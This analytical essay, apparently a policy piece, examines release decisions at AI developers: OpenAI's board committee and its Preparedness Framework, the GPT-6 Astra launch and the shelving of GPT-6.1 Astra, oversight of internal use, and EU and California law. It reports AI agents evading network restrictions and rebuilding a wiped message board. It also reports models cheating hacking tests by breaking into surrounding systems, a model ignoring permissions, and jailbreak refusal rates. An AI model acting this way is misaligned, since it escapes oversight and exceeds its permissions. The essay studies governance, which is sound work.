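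A committee that can require safeguards has more than a veto, because it can send a launch back for narrower access or stricter filters. On paper, this gives it something close to retained authority, although it can only narrow or stop a release and can't order one.

Accounts differ on how much the committee decides in practice. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, wrote that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision. Both could be right if "final say" means the last chance to stop a launch. If the committee has to approve each release, its directors must look at every launch and form a view, but if it only has the right to object, a launch can go ahead without their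 ever discussing it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's approval. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help to choose its directors.

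Anthropic's policy had no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both had to agree, the Responsible Scaling Officer could veto the chief executive's decision. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so the person who may have had a veto was also responsible for research.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. The new policy doesn't commit it to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This gave the executives more discretion, whichever of them decides. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, overall risk doesn't meaningfully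 increase, and it stays more protective than the rival.

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 give less detail on who does what. At Google DeepMind, internal governance councils judge whether a model's safety case is adequate. At Meta, a leadership team approves a release or asks for more work. Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates.

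| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Role of the board | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Its committee oversees, and can require safeguards or stop a release | Limited delegation to executives, with at least a veto for the board |
| Anthropic (policy of 2024 to February 2026) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears of the decision beforehand, as does the Trust | Limited delegation to executives |
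| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Internal governance councils | Unclear | Limited delegation to executives, probably |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Unclear | Limited delegation to executives, probably |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear | Limited delegation to executives |

Company law generally lets directors overrule their managers, even when the board's role in releases is "unclear". But a board with no defined part in the procedure may not hear about a doubtful release in time.

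In all five companies, then, the safety team's advice goes first to executives. This can destroy information even if nobody is very biased. Suppose that, on the scale from no release to full access, the safety team has a bias of −0.1, which makes it slightly too cautious for the board, and the executives have a bias of 0.2 toward release. The board could learn something useful from either of them. But the gap between the team and the executives is 0.3, and in the uniform example advice conveys nothing once the gap reaches 0.25. The executives therefore choose 0.7 for every model, and the board loses 0.123 on average. It would lose less, 0.083, if it ignored everyone. It would lose 0.031 if it took the team's advice directly, and only 0.010 if it let the team decide.

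Real executives can read logs and test results, so they are never this uninformed. The example is still a good reason for a board to get the safety team's unedited report, whoever decides on the release.

### Capability thresholds as limits on discretion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological weapons if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

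This is limited delegation with a cap that depends on the model. Executives can release a harmless model as they like, but they can release a dangerous one only with safeguards. Such a cap works better than a fixed one if someone reliable decides which models count as dangerous.

Suppose the executives have a bias of 0.3. The best single cap is 0.7, which gives the board a loss of 0.054. Now suppose a trustworthy test shows whether the right release is above or below 0.5. The board can set a cap of 0.25 for the more dangerous models and 0.75 for the others, and its loss falls to 0.021. But if the executives classify the models themselves, they can put every model in the safer group. The lower cap then never applies, and the board loses 0.055, slightly more than with the single cap. (These figures again come from the uniform example.)

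At OpenAI, the classification is partly mechanical. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and every covered model goes through the same automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group then makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, which leadership can reject. Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is also a judgement, and no outsider could prove it wrong from the test scores alone.

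In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to explain how it meets new laws, OpenAI (2026) says that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This practice makes it harder to choose a classification for convenience. OpenAI followed it with Astra in August. A company that wants to launch gains little by exaggerating its model's dangers, so the Astra classification is fairly easy to believe. A sceptical director would instead want to check the later claim that the safeguards were good enough.

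### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. By 1 September, it had rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it launched Astra two days later, on the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

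The published evidence shows how hard the second judgement is to check. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who made ten would get past Astra's refusals at least once nearly 60 per cent of the time. Attempts probably aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other layers of protection, such as classifiers and account monitoring. A director would need to know how well all the layers work together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

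OpenAI also built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, although it leaves open whether a model can recognise a test.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, and that OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later. The launch was therefore a choice about how much access to give, so the theory of advice about a scale fits it better than the yes-or-no model.

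The written limits were weakest for the most dangerous models. In 2025, OpenAI's rule for a Critical cyber model was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that a new version was in preparation. In its September post, OpenAI describes Astra's safeguards at length but doesn't mention a new version or a previously written Critical standard. OpenAI's list of safety posts for 7 October to 9 November doesn't include a new framework either.

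So OpenAI may have developed the standard and judged the model by it in the same few weeks. That would do little to limit executives' discretion, because they could set the standard wherever they liked after seeing the model. However, after the Hugging Face attack, the company paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

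OpenAI's post attributes all of these judgements to "we", without naming a decision-maker or mentioning the board's committee. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation and leadership should have approved the release, but the post doesn't confirm either step. Сизов reports the committee's powers but not what it did with them, and adds that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents. The public accounts therefore don't show whether the committee approved the launch, reviewed it or only heard about it.

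OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI's framework gives outside evaluators no power to stop a launch.

### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. On 28 September, one day before its annual developer conference, the company announced that it wouldn't release the model. It has often presented new products at that conference.

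No capability threshold seems to have forced OpenAI to hold off on releasing its new model, since GPT-6 Astra was already Critical and on the market. Saachi Jain cited concerns about the new model's honesty and its respect for permissions. Reporter.gr adds that it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe. Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the company has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but she didn't say where the bar lies.

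The Preparedness Framework could still have influenced the decision. A developer can argue that a dangerous model is safe to release by showing that it reliably follows instructions, and worse results on permissions weaken that argument. The Safety Advisory Group could have found the safeguards insufficient for that reason. Or the leaders could have decided on their own after a summer of embarrassing incidents. Neither CBS News nor Reporter.gr names the body that recommended or made the decision, and neither mentions the board's committee.

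If leaders dropped a planned launch because Jain's team objected, the team has considerable real authority, even without a formal right to decide. If they dropped it to protect the company's reputation, the team might lose the next argument if the company is getting better press. A single decision can't show which explanation is true, but a published record of what the advisory group recommended would help considerably.

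The block was also fairly narrow. By 9 November, OpenAI had published a safety addendum for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest releases. Giving up one model is easier than holding back a whole generation, so the episode is only modest evidence of how OpenAI would behave if caution required it to give up more.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credits the company for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. That objection applies however a company divides authority between its board and its safety team, since both might undervalue harm to people outside the company.

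### A new expert on the committee

On 9 September, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. While working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation under two administrations.

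In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined because he believes OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI. He thinks that AI could soon automate AI research, that progress might then accelerate sharply, and that present training methods could produce systems that work against human control. His rough personal estimates of the risk of such a loss of control are 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make that risk acceptable. He adds that he doesn't mean his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

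Before Christiano joined, the committee already had an expert in Kolter, a professor of machine learning. The other members OpenAI named in 2024 were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel. Christiano has experience of training large models and of testing them for government, some of it recent. In the earlier yes-or-no example, an expert director whose reading was reliable helped the board a great deal, but one whose reading had only an even chance of being informative added almost nothing. Christiano's value to the board therefore depends largely on whether he gets the time and access to examine a model himself, which a committee seat doesn't guarantee.

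His outlook may matter as much as his knowledge. If his colleagues think the danger is smaller, they disagree with him about facts, and future evidence could lead them to agree. A worried safety team may also tell him more than it would tell a less worried director. Chakraborty and Yılmaz found this benefit in choosing directors whose views lean toward those of the people they oversee. But he has one vote, and he still depends on the company's leaders to put a problem on the agenda.

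Christiano doesn't mention any recusals in his statement, but at least one question of recusal could arise. A director might have to judge the work of METR, one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November, and METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center.

He joined six days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, too late to review it as a director. He was on the committee when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the reports of that decision don't say whether he took part.

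### Decisions that come before a release

A committee that controls releases can miss the most dangerous period, which may come before release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that developers use their most advanced systems internally first, often to speed up their own research. In April 2025 they found that governance of this internal use appeared to be absent. They proposed that each company create a board to oversee decisions on internal use and a technical team to monitor the systems and enforce the rules.

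The attack on Hugging Face supports their concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal training and testing between May and July 2026. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of restarting. A right to stop launches would not have helped, because nobody was proposing a launch at any of these points.

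OpenAI's rules cover some internal decisions. The Preparedness Framework applies to agents used only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. A model at the High cyber level also needs safeguards against its own misconduct before large-scale internal use. Under the attorneys general's terms, the committee also oversees safety practices during development. However, someone would have to tell the committee about odd network traffic, and in May even the engineers didn't know that the traffic mattered.

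Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and that the earlier ones may already have made it inevitable. A board can't review them all, so to have real influence it would need to choose a few of those earlier decisions and ask to see them.

### What outside assessors think of the rules

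*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

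The gap was widest for governance, which includes decision-making and oversight. The median score was 20 per cent, but a developer that combined the best practices would score 75. Developers have less excuse for low scores here than on, say, measuring unknown risks, because setting clear decision rights needs no scientific breakthrough. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear at most companies who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

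These scores measure what the companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 change. Still, a board can't hold its executives to a limit that nobody has written down, so vague documents are a problem even where current practice is good.

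Rosenbacke and colleagues set a test that a company could pass by publishing four things: the name of the person who owns a decision, the date when the arrangement took effect, a number that others can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's framework has a date, but it assigns decisions to "leadership" without naming anyone and includes no commitment to count challenges or stops. Someone used a stop when GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, but outsiders can't tell who.

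They would also have each company record its decision before acting on it, along with any objections from people whose pay doesn't depend on approval. Later reviewers would judge the decision by what the company knew at the time. They warn that judging only by results would reward needless caution, just as judging surgeons only by their death rates rewards those who turn away the sickest patients. The records would also provide the list of objections that accident inquiries lack.

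Embedded evaluators gain information about a developer's work but no right to decide on its releases. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that evaluators can look and warn but not stop anything, and they propose as the next step a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a release. Short of that, a board could ask the evaluators to report directly to its safety committee. The directors would then have a second account of the evidence, which the executives hadn't edited.

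In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires somebody with the authority, information and time to use that ability. A tool like Control Room helps with technical control, but somebody still has to decide when to use it.

### What the law requires

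Lawmakers have begun to require developers to say who is responsible, but they mostly let the company choose who decides. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assign four jobs: overseeing the management of systemic risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking it independently. For example, a board committee could oversee risk management, and a chief risk officer could support and monitor it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

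California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to describe the internal governance that implements it. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't clear what would count as a violation. The fine is small compared with the value of a major launch. It also gives companies a reason to make only limited, vague commitments, since a precise rule is easier to break.

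OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible for the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk under the European code, but the framework doesn't specify whether those directors could stop a European launch approved by the leadership in California. European medicines law goes much further, requiring a Qualified Person to certify each batch of a medicine before its release.

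The legal definition of the risk is also broader than OpenAI's own. The Frontier Governance Framework covers incidents that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Some releases could therefore raise a legal question without triggering OpenAI's stricter internal limits.

The executives can propose changes to the newer framework. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI promises to publish its reasons within 30 days of a change, so outsiders may learn of a looser limit only after it has taken effect. A board that relies on written limits would be better off with the right to approve changes to them than just being told.
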